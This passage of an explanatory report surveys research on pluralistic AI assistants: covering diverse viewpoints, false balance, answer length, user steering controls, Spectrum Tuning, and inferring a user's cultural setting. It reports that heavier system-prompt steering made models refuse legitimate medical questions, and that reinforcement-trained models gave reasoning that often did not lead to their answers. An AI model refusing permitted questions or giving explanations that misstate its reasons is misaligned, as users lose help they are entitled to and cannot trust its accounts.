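| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | **0.441** |

The trained model beat GPT-5.4 by eight points on situations like those it had trained on, but scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4 on the questions from elsewhere. Training clearly helped Qwen3-8B on both tests, but its advantage over larger models is smaller than the first column suggests, and part of it may come from the wording of the prompt. The untrained models were told to give historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, which are kinds of analysis rather than opinions people hold.

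The training data has a similar weakness. A language model wrote most of the perspectives, and people reviewed them. The trained model's ten perspectives on playing video games when there is no work to do included happiness, productivity and the right to privacy. These are considerations one person could weigh together. They don't show who disagrees with whom, and few people base their opinion of video games at work on the right to privacy.

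### What the altered judge measures

The scores in the last column of the table are not directly comparable with the 0.35 to 0.41 that people gave the earlier models, because they measure something different. In the automated version of the original test, a language model predicts how much a particular participant would feel that a response represents their view. Fu and colleagues point out that this tends to favour a response that takes one stance, which disadvantages a model trained to give several. They therefore told the judging model to look for at least one clear perspective that matched the participant's view, and not to mark a response down for containing others.

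A gun owner may feel that a six-paragraph answer on gun policy hardly represents him if one paragraph states his view well and the other five give other people's opinions. The original judge should predict a low rating for that response, and the altered judge should give it a high one.

The altered version is arguably closer to the definition of Overton pluralism, which requires a response to contain each view and doesn't mention how readers feel. The original is more useful to designers, because including a view does little for the people who hold it if they can't find or recognise it. Fu and colleagues describe their version as an adjusted setting, not a replacement. It can be used to compare the models in their table with one another, but not to show that any of them represents people better than the eight earlier models did.

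### False balance

False balance, or treating a fringe position as equal to a well-supported one, often starts with a journalist's wish to be fair, according to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026). Interest groups can exploit that wish to spread doubt, as the tobacco industry did. Correcting the weaker view in the same article may not be enough, because even a fact-checked false claim can sway readers. An assistant that adds "some people disagree" to a settled question can therefore mislead users even if it then explains why those people are wrong.

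The OvertonScore does not prevent this. It counts any view that participants hold, and a response scores higher for representing it. Wu and Bodhwani recommend pairing coverage with precision, which they call validity. This penalises invented positions, but a false belief with many supporters would still pass unless someone judged whether it was defensible.

A better safeguard is to decide first which parts of a question are matters of fact. Stray and colleagues limited their study to disagreements about values, so they asked whether people favoured carbon taxes and not whether the climate was changing. Many requests involve both facts and values. Someone who asks about car-free streets may want to know what happened to shops in cities that tried them, and whether a quieter street is worth a longer walk from the car. The assistant should answer the first part from the evidence, with a single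 answer if the evidence supports one, and set out the competing views only on the second.

User complaints won't reliably show which questions are contested. In Stray and colleagues' study, balanced responses attracted more accusations of false balance than default ones, even though the team had chosen issues that divide the public. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Public funding for private schooling is a typical contested question, but the participant was sure of the answer.

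### Length

Fisher and colleagues warn that responses with many views become long and tiring to read, and may include irrelevant material just to cover everything. When Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan limited answers to 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words, every model they tested asserted more of the listed arguments as the limit rose, but none asserted more than 58.4 per cent of them, even at 1,000 words. Each argument also took up a smaller share of the answer, falling from between 12 and 20 per cent at the 50-word limit to between 4 and 6 per cent at the 1,000-word limit.

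Short answers were unpredictable as well as incomplete. Only 13 to 22 per cent of the arguments, or one or two of the roughly nine per question, appeared in at least half of a model's responses at every limit from 50 to 200 words. Two people who ask a voice assistant the same question may therefore hear different arguments without being able to tell.

A model that tries to be thorough may also list more views than there are. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test built from online debates, found that models overestimated the number of viewpoints in a discussion. Splitting one opinion into three adds no new view and makes that opinion look more popular than it is.

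Full coverage is therefore a poor target for most answers. Few people would want a smart speaker to read out 17 views on defunding the police. Stray and colleagues' two short paragraphs would represent only a few of those views, yet similar responses won wide approval from both sides. For quick questions, a designer can choose a few positions in advance, so that everyone gets the same ones, and offer the rest on request. A student preparing for a debate or an official summarising a consultation has more reason to want the complete list.

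### Who decides what is reasonable

Someone has to choose the set of views, and each of these research teams chose it differently. Poole-Dayan and colleagues took it from Americans' votes, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan from a professional debater, and Fu and colleagues mostly from a language model. Stray and colleagues used the two sides of a standard survey question. A response could do well by one standard and badly by another. Fisher and colleagues note that the philosopher John Rawls, whose idea of reasonable pluralism underlies much of this work, deliberately left "reasonable" vague.

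Voting keeps the designer's own opinions from determining the list, but it reflects whoever votes, and this sample comes from one country. The gun question refers to the Second Amendment, and a British or Japanese sample would divide along different lines, if it divided much at all. Translating an American list wouldn't solve the problem. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that a model's political neutrality shifted with the language of the prompt. The imbalance had the same direction in all 16 languages tested, but its size varied. Wu and Bodhwani suggest letting the set of reasonable views differ between populations. The designer would then at least have to state whose range of views an answer is meant to cover.

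A designer could also require a minimum level of support, such as 5 per cent of the population. This would remove the groups of one and shorten the answers, and users could check the rule and object to it. But it would also remove some views that matter because of who holds them. Wheelchair users might fall below the threshold in a survey about car-free streets, even though a ban on cars could determine whether they can reach the shops. On such questions, a designer should ask the people most affected as well as a cross-section of the public.

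## Letting users redirect the answer

A reader who asks about car-free streets and gets two balanced paragraphs may still want a shorter answer, or the case as a shopkeeper would put it. She needs a way to ask for that change, and the model has to make it without changing anything else. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, observe that most end users have little influence over how developers build these systems. The controls in the interface are therefore nearly the only influence they have.

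### Five kinds of control

| Control | What the user sees | Effort | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up message | A text box under the answer | Finding the right words each time | Alternatives the user hasn't thought of |
| Saved instructions | A note in the settings | Writing it once and keeping it up to date | That an old note is shaping a new answer |
| Preset personality | A short menu of styles | One choice | The instructions behind each name |
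| Editable assumptions | A line stating how the assistant read the request | Reading it, and correcting it if it is wrong | Assumptions the model made without noticing |
| Generated options | Sliders, menus or buttons made for this request | Reading them and trying them out | Whatever the model left off the list |

A follow-up message is enough to redirect many answers. If the assistant has sorted a desktop by file type, "by project instead" is quick to type and hard to misread. It is harder to describe how much of a change you want. One user who asked a chatbot for a shorter text complained, "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%."

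Corrections also accumulate over a conversation. According to *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025), chat interfaces limit users to a single thread, and those that allow edits to an earlier message typically erase everything after it. A user who tries three versions and prefers the first has to scroll back to find it.

Saved instructions spare users from repeating themselves, but they don't suit every request. A nurse who has told her assistant to be brief may later ask for a bedtime story for her daughter and get a very short one, having forgotten the instruction. For *Dynamic Prompt Middleware*, Drosos, Williams and colleagues (2024) surveyed 38 employees of a large software company, several of whom wanted to carry their settings over to later questions and sessions. Their prototype lets users pin a setting so that it applies to every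 later answer in the session. Pinned settings stay in a control panel, where users are more likely to notice one that no longer fits.

A preset personality takes the least effort to choose but is the least clear about what it changes, because one name can bundle several changes. Someone who picks "friendly" for its tone may also get gentler criticism of her draft without asking for it.

An editable statement of assumptions suits a request with one likely reading. The assistant answers at once and adds, "I assumed you wanted the files sorted by type and nothing deleted." The user can change either assumption, and if both are right, she hasn't had to spend time on a clarifying question. But the statement can only include assumptions that the model detects. Drosos and colleagues' prototype, which fills in a set of options with guesses before it answers, comes closest to testing this control.

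### Options made for the request

*Luminate* (2023) describes an early system that generated options for creative writing. A writer types a request such as "write a story about a rabbit". The model lists ways such stories can differ, such as genre, setting and tone, with several values for each. A program then repeatedly picks a random value for each and has the model write a matching story, until it has dozens. The writer sees the stories as dots on a canvas. She can arrange the dots by genre and setting, zoom in to read titles or summaries, and ask for more stories like one she has found.

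Fourteen professional writers tried the system for up to 25 minutes each. Ten preferred it to the AI tools they already used for creative writing, and all of them chose ChatGPT as the comparison. They compared the two from memory, since nobody did the same task with both. Eight went on to use the system for about two weeks and still preferred it for brainstorming, but these eight had volunteered to continue.

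Drosos and colleagues used generated options to let users adjust explanations, where the user wants one good answer rather than a pool of ideas. In their example, a user pastes in a spreadsheet formula and asks what it does. One copy of the model reads the request and generates three options, which set the explanation's level of detail, areas of focus and purpose. It also selects a starting value for each. A second copy writes the explanation using those values. When the user changes the purpose from applying the formula to troubleshooting it, the second copy rewrites the explanation.

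The team compared this version with one that showed the same fixed list of options for every request. Sixteen people did three tasks with each version, with up to seven minutes per task. On average, they preferred the generated options, with a score of 2.81 on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the generated options) to 7 (strong preference for the fixed list), where 4 meant no preference. They also found the generated options slightly more demanding, with an average of 3.31 on the same kind of scale.

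Drosos and colleagues didn't include an ordinary chatbot for comparison, so the study can't show whether either kind of option works better than typing a follow-up. They left it out because the people they surveyed had said they wanted control, but that doesn't mean they would do better with it.

Others have since built on the idea. Microsoft's *Promptions helps make AI prompting more precise with dynamic UI controls* presents an open-source framework that lets developers add generated options to their own assistants. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) go further by having the model build a whole interface for the task instead of replying in chat.

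In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared their system, Malleable Prompting, with ordinary chat. The system turns phrases in the user's request into controls. In "Write a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs", "funny" becomes a slider and "3 paragraphs" becomes a counter. The user can also select any other phrase and turn it into a control. Clicking a control highlights the words in the answer that it made more or less likely.

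Twelve people who use language models daily did one task with the system and another in an ordinary chat. Qwen3-8B wrote the text in both. Each task was to reproduce three versions of an email or an explanation without editing the text by hand. Every version had four target properties, such as a formal tone or a bulleted layout. On average, participants matched 3.61 of the four properties with the system's controls and 3.31 in the chat.

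That is a modest gain, and the test may have favoured the controls, because the team drew the target properties from the list of common preferences it had used to design the controls. The gap between the controls and the chat was much larger in participants' ratings than in their results. They rated the controls 6.42 out of 7 for getting closer to the output they wanted, and the chat 3.58. Even so, eight of the twelve said that plain prompting was often better for simple, well-defined tasks.

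### Too many options, and options nobody touches

Writers using *Luminate* got 40 drafts for each request, and several found this overwhelming. On average, each writer made 4.3 requests, which produced about 170 drafts, and looked at about 14 of them. A novelist looking for a plot may be glad of the extra drafts, but someone who wants to word an email probably isn't. One writer preferred ChatGPT because it was simple and he didn't need anything complicated. Two others suggested starting with fewer and simpler drafts and offering more later.

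Some study participants make little use of the controls they have. *Luminate*'s writers used the button for arranging drafts 1.8 times on average, and at least one never pressed it. In the Malleable Prompting study, people made 277 sliders and moved them 659 times in total. They also made 253 other controls, such as menus and on–off switches, but adjusted those only 110 times in total, so at least 143 of them were never changed after being created. Some of those users may have chosen the right value at the start.

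All of these people were volunteers who had just completed a tutorial, so people probably use the controls less in ordinary life. Someone who never changes a setting gets one answer and some extra clutter from an open-interpretation design, so that answer has to be as good as a single-answer design's. Drosos and colleagues' approach handles this well because the preselected values let the assistant answer immediately. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing controls only when a task looks exploratory. For most requests, a designer could show the answer and one line of assumptions, and put everything else behind a button.

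### Whether models adapt to a particular user

A control only helps if the model acts on it. *Spectrum Tuning*, by Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), tests how well models use new information in the prompt when it conflicts with what they would otherwise predict. The paper calls this in-context steerability and distinguishes it from using a skill the model already has. For example, a model given a few sample translations can 
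rely on its existing ability to translate, but a model given a few of one person's survey answers has to adjust its predictions to fit information about her that it could not have learned in training.

The test prompt begins with a description of the task, followed by a series of questions with the person's real answers. At each new question, a program checks how much probability the model gave to the answer that the person actually chose, and converts it into a loss:

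$$\text{loss}_k = -\log p(y_k \mid z, y_0, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

Here $z$ is the description, $y_k$ is the answer to predict, and the other $y$ terms are the person's earlier answers. The prompt also includes the questions. A lower loss is better. For multiple-choice questions, the program also records how often the model's first choice was correct.

The team compared pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to act as assistants. The models came from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and had 8 to 14 billion parameters. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 comparisons, raised it in 7 and made no significant difference in 33. On ordinary tests of ability, by contrast, it raised accuracy in 8 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

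Gemma's predictions of individual people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, show what went wrong. The last column converts each loss back into a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms:

| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Accuracy | Loss | Probability of the real answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 42.1% | 1.50 | 22% |
| Instruction-tuned | 40.4% | 4.10 | 1.7% |
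| Spectrum-tuned | **42.6%** | **1.36** | **26%** |

The instruction-tuned model's first choice was nearly as good as the pretrained model's, but it gave that choice far too much probability. When it was wrong, it gave the right answer almost none. A user who sees only one answer wouldn't notice this. It matters more when an assistant uses its own confidence to decide whether to ask a clarifying question.

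Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes but did not test them. Instruction tuning may give a model expectations that a few examples can't shift, focus too much on tasks with one right answer, or fit models too closely to particular benchmarks.

### Training on many valid answers

Their remedy, also called Spectrum Tuning, trains a model on tasks that have many valid answers:

1. The team gathered data from more than 40 sources, including individuals' opinions, poems in a set form and random draws of numbers.
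2. Training starts from the pretrained model, before any instruction tuning.
3. For each task, a program joins the description and several examples into one sequence, in random order. It leaves out the description a fifth of the time, so that the model has to work out the task from the examples.
4. The model predicts the sequence, but training corrects it only on the answers and ignores its predictions of descriptions and questions.
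5. The model sees the data only once, which encourages it to learn how often each answer occurs and not to memorise particular ones.

This training rewards both variety and adaptation. When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over every answer that fits it. By the fifth answer, it does best by using the previous four.

On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, the Spectrum-tuned models had a lower loss than the pretrained ones in 14 of 15 comparisons. Their accuracy was about the same in 10, better in 3 and worse in 2. The method avoids the damage from instruction tuning but adds little accuracy. It increased variety much more. Each model answered each of 22 tasks 100 times, given a description but no examples. Spectrum-tuned Gemma gave 40.5 different valid answers on average, while the better of the other two versions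 gave 6.2.

The resulting models are not ready to use as assistants, since they generally did worse than instruction-tuned models on standard tests of ability. They also often ignored precise requirements such as "in five words", which is the kind of request a length control sends.

In a more encouraging side experiment, the team applied the same training to models that had already been instruction-tuned. Their average multiple-choice loss was 8 per cent above that of the standard method, compared with 162 per cent above without the extra training. Instruction tuning seems to suppress the ability more than it destroys it, though a usable assistant would also have to keep following short instructions.

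Different controls therefore depend on different abilities. A switch that adds "use bullet points" relies on following instructions, which instruction tuning improves, but a feature that learns a user's style from her old emails relies on in-context steerability, which instruction tuning often harms. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a few examples to help a model compare candidate responses on several attributes and choose the one that fits the user's preferences. Here the model judges how well a response fits the user's taste, which may be easier than writing one that fits.

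### Turning up the system prompt

Companies often put a persona or a set of limits in the system prompt, but models can drift back to being a general helpful assistant. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that was told to act as a six-year-old but, when asked for the melting point of iron, answered 1,538 degrees Celsius.

Their method, a form of contrastive decoding, makes the system prompt stronger without retraining the model. Before choosing each word, or part of a word, a model gives every candidate a score called a logit. The method calculates the scores twice, once with the custom system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant", and then exaggerates the difference:

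$$p_\alpha = \text{softmax}\big(z^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}})\big)$$

Here $z^{\text{sys}}$ and $z^{\text{def}}$ are the scores under the custom and default prompts, $\alpha$ is the strength, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. At $\alpha = 0$ the model behaves normally.

Suppose the only candidates are "1,538" and "hot". They score 5 and 1 with the default prompt, and 3 and 2 with the child persona, so the persona lowers the score for "1,538" by 2 and raises the score for "hot" by 1. With the persona alone, the model outputs "1,538" with a probability of 73 per cent. At $\alpha = 1$, the method applies those changes a second time, which gives scores of 1 and 3 and raises the probability of "hot" to 88 per cent.

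Dong and colleagues tested five models. One test checked whether they met explicit requirements, such as a word limit. Another gave them a specialist role, such as medical assistant, and counted how often they accepted relevant questions and refused irrelevant ones. A third told them to answer maths problems as a strong or a weak student, where success as a weak student means getting more of them wrong. The table shows two of the models:

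| Model and strength | Requirements met | Relevant questions accepted | Irrelevant questions refused | Maths, strong student | Maths, weak student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0 | 71.8% | 98.9% | 17.9% | 83.5% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1 | 80.3% | 72.5% | 60.6% | 75.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2 | 76.7% | 43.9% | 80.7% | 65.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, 0 | 66.9% | 88.8% | 33.1% | 92.5% | 91.0% |
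| Qwen-2.5-14B, 1 | 68.0% | 83.8% | 46.5% | 90.0% | 31.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, 2 | 61.0% | 75.0% | 59.2% | 75.5% | 11.0% |

Without the method, Qwen almost ignored the instruction to answer as a weak student and got 91 per cent of the problems right. The gains were smaller for ordinary requirements, averaging about 3 percentage points at a strength of 1, and most of that came from Llama. At a strength of 2, four of the five models met fewer requirements than with no adjustment.

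The models also became worse at telling relevant questions from irrelevant ones than the refusal figures suggest. All five rejected more legitimate questions as the strength rose. At a strength of 2, Llama rejected more than half of the legitimate medical questions.

A more specific contrast largely fixed this. The team replaced the default prompt with one describing the unwanted behaviour, an overly helpful assistant that answers everything. Llama then accepted 96.2 per cent of relevant questions and refused 62.8 per cent of irrelevant ones at a strength of 3. But it still refused under 5 per cent of irrelevant questions written to trick it.

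The sliders in Malleable Prompting use nearly the same calculation. They compare the model's predictions with and without a phrase such as "funny", then multiply the difference by a number from 0 to 3, where 1 is normal. To check whether the results matched the slider's position, the developers used GPT-5-mini to rate them on a seven-point scale. Each step of the slider changed the rating by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.32 when they put a number in the prompt instead, such as "formality: 2/7". A perfectly calibrated control would score 1, so the slider produced about 60 per cent of the intended change. One participant found they had to try the maximum first to learn what the middle settings meant.

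The method roughly doubles the computation for each answer. It also needs the model's scores for every candidate word, so it suits companies that run an open-weight model themselves better than those that rent access to a closed one.

### Training a model to answer from a perspective

Steerable pluralism requires a model to work out what a perspective implies for a new question, not just change its tone. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) tested whether training a model to reason before answering would help.

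They used two datasets. In Value Kaleidoscope, the model reads a situation, such as stealing food to feed orphans, and a value, such as the right to life and wellbeing. It has to decide whether the value supports the action, opposes it or does neither. In OpinionQA, it gets a survey question and a group of Americans, such as liberals, and has to pick that group's most common answer.

The most successful method was reinforcement learning with a very simple reward. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, several times for each question. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, whatever the reasoning. The researchers compared this with fine-tuning on answers alone and on examples of reasoning written by people or by GPT-4.1 Mini:

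| Model and method | Value Kaleidoscope | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompted to reason | 62.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on answers | 77.1% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on people's reasoning | 78.7% | – |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini's reasoning | 76.9% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning | **81.1%** | **72.3%** |
| GPT-4.1, prompted to reason | 76.5% | 66.3% |

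Most of the improvement over prompting came from labelled examples of the task, since fine-tuning on answers alone gained about 14 points on each dataset. Reinforcement learning added another 4 or 5 points. With a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, it added 2.5 points on Value Kaleidoscope but less than one on OpinionQA. Reinforcement learning matched the other methods on Value Kaleidoscope with 10 to 20 per cent of the training examples, but a designer who has no labelled answers for a perspective can't use it.

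The reasoning also predicted the answer less reliably. The researchers gave the reasoning to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without naming the perspective, and asked which answer it led to. For the model trained by reinforcement learning, Claude's choice matched the actual answer 77.3 per cent of the time on Value Kaleidoscope and 70.3 per cent on OpinionQA, compared with 89.6 and 94.6 per cent for the model fine-tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini's reasoning.

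The researchers read 20 of the mismatches, and in all of them the assistant weighed several views with phrases such as "on the other hand". That may be good reasoning, but it is a poor explanation for a user who wants to know why the assistant, speaking as a shopkeeper, opposed the scheme.

OpinionQA's definition of a correct answer is a more serious problem for a designer. A model with a perfect score would give every liberal the majority liberal view, including the many who disagree with it. That can help a user who asks what liberals tend to think, but it would misrepresent a liberal who disagrees with the majority and asks the assistant to draft a letter in her own voice. Neither dataset tests whether the model can argue a position well for several paragraphs.

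### When one change brings others

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured how often asking an assistant to change one property of a text also changes others. For example, a teacher might ask for a story to be made harder to read and get one that is also more formal. They scored texts on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, using fixed formulas rather than a language model's judgement. Each score runs from 0 to 1, so a text is a point in a four-dimensional space and a request specifies a move to another point.

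Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the text the user wants and $\hat{z}$ the text she gets. The steering error is the distance between what she wants and what she gets, $\lVert z^* - \hat{z} \rVert$. The team splits this error into miscalibration and orthogonality. Miscalibration is the error along the direction of the request, divided by the size of the change requested. Orthogonality, their measure of side effects, is the error at right angles to the request, divided by the size of the change the model actually made.

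Suppose the teacher's story scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.3 for formality. She wants to raise difficulty to 0.6 and keep formality the same, but the new version scores 0.5 on both. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.22$. Difficulty fell 0.1 short of the 0.3 increase she wanted, so miscalibration is $0.1/0.3 \approx 0.33$. Formality rose by 0.2 and the story moved about 0.28 in total, so orthogonality is $0.2/0.28 \approx 0.71$.

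Real models did about as badly. The team gave them 2,048 rewriting requests, each asking for changes to three of the four properties. The lowest median orthogonality for any model was 0.718, from Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models were better at making the right amount of change but hardly reduced side effects. The tests covered models up to GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, so newer ones may do better.

The side effects followed patterns in ordinary writing. Difficult texts are often formal, and when the team asked for a more difficult text without mentioning formality, Llama made it more formal too. Requests that went against this pattern were harder to satisfy, with a steering error of 0.535 when a request moved difficulty and formality in opposite directions, compared with 0.404 when it moved them together. A doctor who wants a precise but informal leaflet is therefore asking for a combination that models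 have trouble producing.

The side effects remained severe even with more detailed prompts, including some that told the model to change nothing else. Generating several rewrites and keeping the best one helped. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a steering error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 from a single attempt. But doubling the number of attempts never reduced the error by more than 0.031, so further gains soon required many more attempts.

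Chang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, in a simpler test with only difficulty and formality and a request to change one of them. These are average scores, where lower is better:

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| No training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | **0.119** | **0.294** | 0.160 |
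| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | **0.025** |

The untrained model's low score for side effects is misleading because the model copied the original text unchanged in 13 per cent of cases, and an unchanged text has no side effects but a miscalibration of 1. Training stopped the copying and cut the total error by 60 per cent, but side effects rose slightly. Rewarding the model only for avoiding side effects made it much worse at making the change the user wanted.

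Because side effects are likely, users need to be able to see and undo them. Malleable Prompting keeps every version on a branching diagram, and people rated it 6.58 out of 7 for comparing versions, versus 3.08 for chat. A prototype in *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025) lets users regenerate one section of an answer without changing the rest. Preliminary findings were positive, but the sample was small and the prototype only simulated a working system.

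Changing an answer's style can also make it less accurate. Chang and colleagues didn't check whether the rewrites stayed factually accurate, but Dong and colleagues' strong-student test shows that heavy steering can reduce correctness even when the instruction is to do well. At a steering strength of 1, maths accuracy changed by no more than 2.5 points in four of the five models and fell by 8 points in Llama. At a strength of 2, it fell in all five, by between 7.5 and 18 points.

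The conflict can start with the user's own request. One participant in the Malleable Prompting study used the highlights to discover that a prompt's request to emphasize the work's contributions conflicted with its request for factual accuracy. Most users won't have these highlights. An assistant that rewrites a medicine leaflet to be shorter and friendlier should therefore check the new version against the original before showing it, because a missing dose is much harder to notice than the wrong tone.

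## Inferring a user's cultural setting

A user who asks an assistant how hot to set her oven rarely says which country she is in, because she takes her temperature scale for granted. For the same reason, she won't think to add this information through a slider or a settings menu. The assistant has to work out her cultural setting from what she tells it, from her account or device, or from cultural cues, which are any details in the conversation that suggest that setting, such as a shop name or a greeting.

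A user may have more than one cultural setting. A French nurse who has moved to Texas needs Fahrenheit for her oven, 911 for an ambulance, and Celsius when she tells her mother in Lyon about the weather. The assistant may need to know her country of origin, her country of residence or her current location, depending on the question.

### Five sources and whom they get wrong

| Source | Typical error | Cost to privacy |
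|---|---|---|
| Asking the user | A migrant names the country she comes from when the assistant needed the one she lives in | Low if she can decline, though she may not want to discuss her immigration status |
| Account settings | A migrant's account still lists the country she left | The company keeps the information and links it to her name |
| Device location | A traveller wants a recipe for her kitchen at home | It reveals her movements if it is more precise than a country |
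| Language | A second-language speaker writes in English, or several countries share her language | The assistant collects nothing new, but she may not realise what it infers |
| Cues in the conversation | A migrant's name suggests one country and her postcode another | They can reveal an ethnicity or religion she never mentioned |

The best source of information about a user's setting depends on the request. For an ambulance number, the device's location is better than anything in the account, because the caller may be travelling. For a tax deadline, location can mislead, and the assistant may have to ask. It could ask the nurse in Texas, "Which country do you pay tax in?" Asking "Where are you from?" would be more intrusive and wouldn't establish which deadline applies.

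Disclosure is riskier for some users than for others. In *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026), students wanted an assistant to understand where they came from, but worried about inaccurate or stereotyped answers and about the privacy of their data, particularly their visa status.

An assistant can also pick up cues that the user didn't offer as information about herself. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out in *Presumed Cultural Identity* that a chatbot may learn a user's name by asking for it, by reading a CV or from stored memory. A user who wants her CV shortened, for example, hasn't asked for advice suited to the origin of her surname.

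Even a correct inference can be unwelcome. *I, Robot?* (2025) is a first-person account of a personalised communication aid that suggests phrases for its user to say. Its suggestions sometimes mentioned the user's religious background when it was irrelevant to the conversation, which risked awkwardness with people who might not share it.

In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, Google researchers van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) asked 5,629 people in 13 countries which identities mattered most to their culture and which were sensitive for AI to depict or describe. Of those who chose religion or tradition as important, 66 per cent also called it sensitive, compared with 42 per cent for the area where they live. The question was about depiction, not data storage, so the results are only indirect evidence on privacy. Still, they favour using a rough location where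 that is enough, such as for choosing a temperature scale, over inferring or storing a user's religion.

### What language leaves open

Language is the easiest clue to a user's cultural setting, because every message has one. But *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) notes that French is an official language in 29 countries. The paper's test, LocQA, has 44 questions, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", in 12 languages, with 2,156 answers for 49 places. Only a question's language hints at where the user is.

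They gave the questions to 32 models. In languages other than English, 50 per cent of responses included the US answer. Some overlap is legitimate because local and US answers can be the same (the drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the US), but they matched only 26 per cent of the time. Models usually mentioned the US alongside a correct local answer. In 6.5 per cent of responses, they replaced the local answer with the American one. For example, when asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, a model gave the date of the US Constitution.

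Models are much more likely to give the local answer when the prompt names the country. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. Across seven models, English questions that began "I live in [country]" usually got the local answer at least ten percentage points more often than the same questions in the local language with no country named.

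Adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a city, removed much of that gap. The models tested are now old, and the added word always matched the culture being tested. Outside the experiment, a local word may not match the user's own setting. Someone in Manchester who asks about omakase, a Japanese style of meal, may still want prices in pounds.

### Identifying the country and then ignoring it

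A model can identify a user's country without adapting its answer to it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests this with CAPRI, a dataset of 4,992 conversations about images. The imagined users come from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US.

In one conversation, a user wants help with a thermometer and gives customer support a name and phone number. The American user is James, on (302) 555-0182, and the French one is Antoine, on 06 12 34 56 78. The rest of the conversation is the same for every country, and it ends with the user asking what temperature the thermometer shows. Each conversation has six versions, with increasingly strong cues:

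1. The final question alone.
2. The whole conversation, with neutral phrases in place of the cues.
3. The conversation up to the first cue, followed by the question.
4. The conversation up to the second cue, followed by the question.
5. The whole conversation with both cues.
6. The neutral conversation with "I am from" and the country added.

In one task, the models named the user's country. In a separate task, they answered the user's question with a number and a unit, and a program checked whether the unit was the one used in that country. The second task covered the 3,672 conversations about temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. The prompt told the models to suit the answer to the user's cultural background, but not to work out that background first.

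With no cues, the models almost never named the right country, and they chose the right unit about 30 to 60 per cent of the time. With one cue, they named the country correctly around 80 per cent of the time, and with two, almost always. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. When the user stated the country outright, the gap between knowing the country and choosing the right units narrowed for every model except Llama 3.2, which still often used the wrong units.

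The unit scores need a baseline, because most of these countries use metric units. A program that ignored the conversation and always answered in metric units and US dollars would be right about 74 per cent of the time. It would be wrong only on prices outside the US and on measurements for American and British users. A model can therefore get a fairly high average score without adapting to any user.

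Miao and colleagues improved the models' choice of units by telling them to infer the user's background before answering. The best model of each family they tested this way then chose the right units at least as often as it named the right country. It can do better on units because a model that mistakes a French user for a Brazilian still picks Celsius.

Smaller models benefited less. With both cues present, the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 explicitly reasoned from the inferred country to its answer 93 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the smallest version. A designer can add this instruction to the system prompt, though the extra reasoning takes time. The models in the study were small or built for speed, and the strongest current models may not need the instruction.

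Miao and colleagues checked the conversations by having people play the chatbot. The participants had lived in the relevant country for at least five of the previous 15 years, though most now lived in the US or UK. They chose the expected unit 91 per cent of the time. When the team mixed in conversations with American users, participants got only 75 per cent of those right, so people don't always switch units either.

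CAPRI makes inference easier than it is in real life because both cues in a conversation always point to the same country. For example, it has no user named Wei Zhang with a Los Angeles postcode. A name suggests where someone's family comes from, while a postcode or the voltage of a lamp suggests where they live. A model that does well on CAPRI may still do badly when these cues conflict.

The remaining 1,320 conversations involve questions with no correct answer, such as whether a clock shows afternoon or evening, or whether a basket holds "some" eggs or "half". As cues accumulated, models' answers varied more between countries, but not always in ways that reflected the country. For example, when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite described ten clocks, adding one cue changed an "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries.

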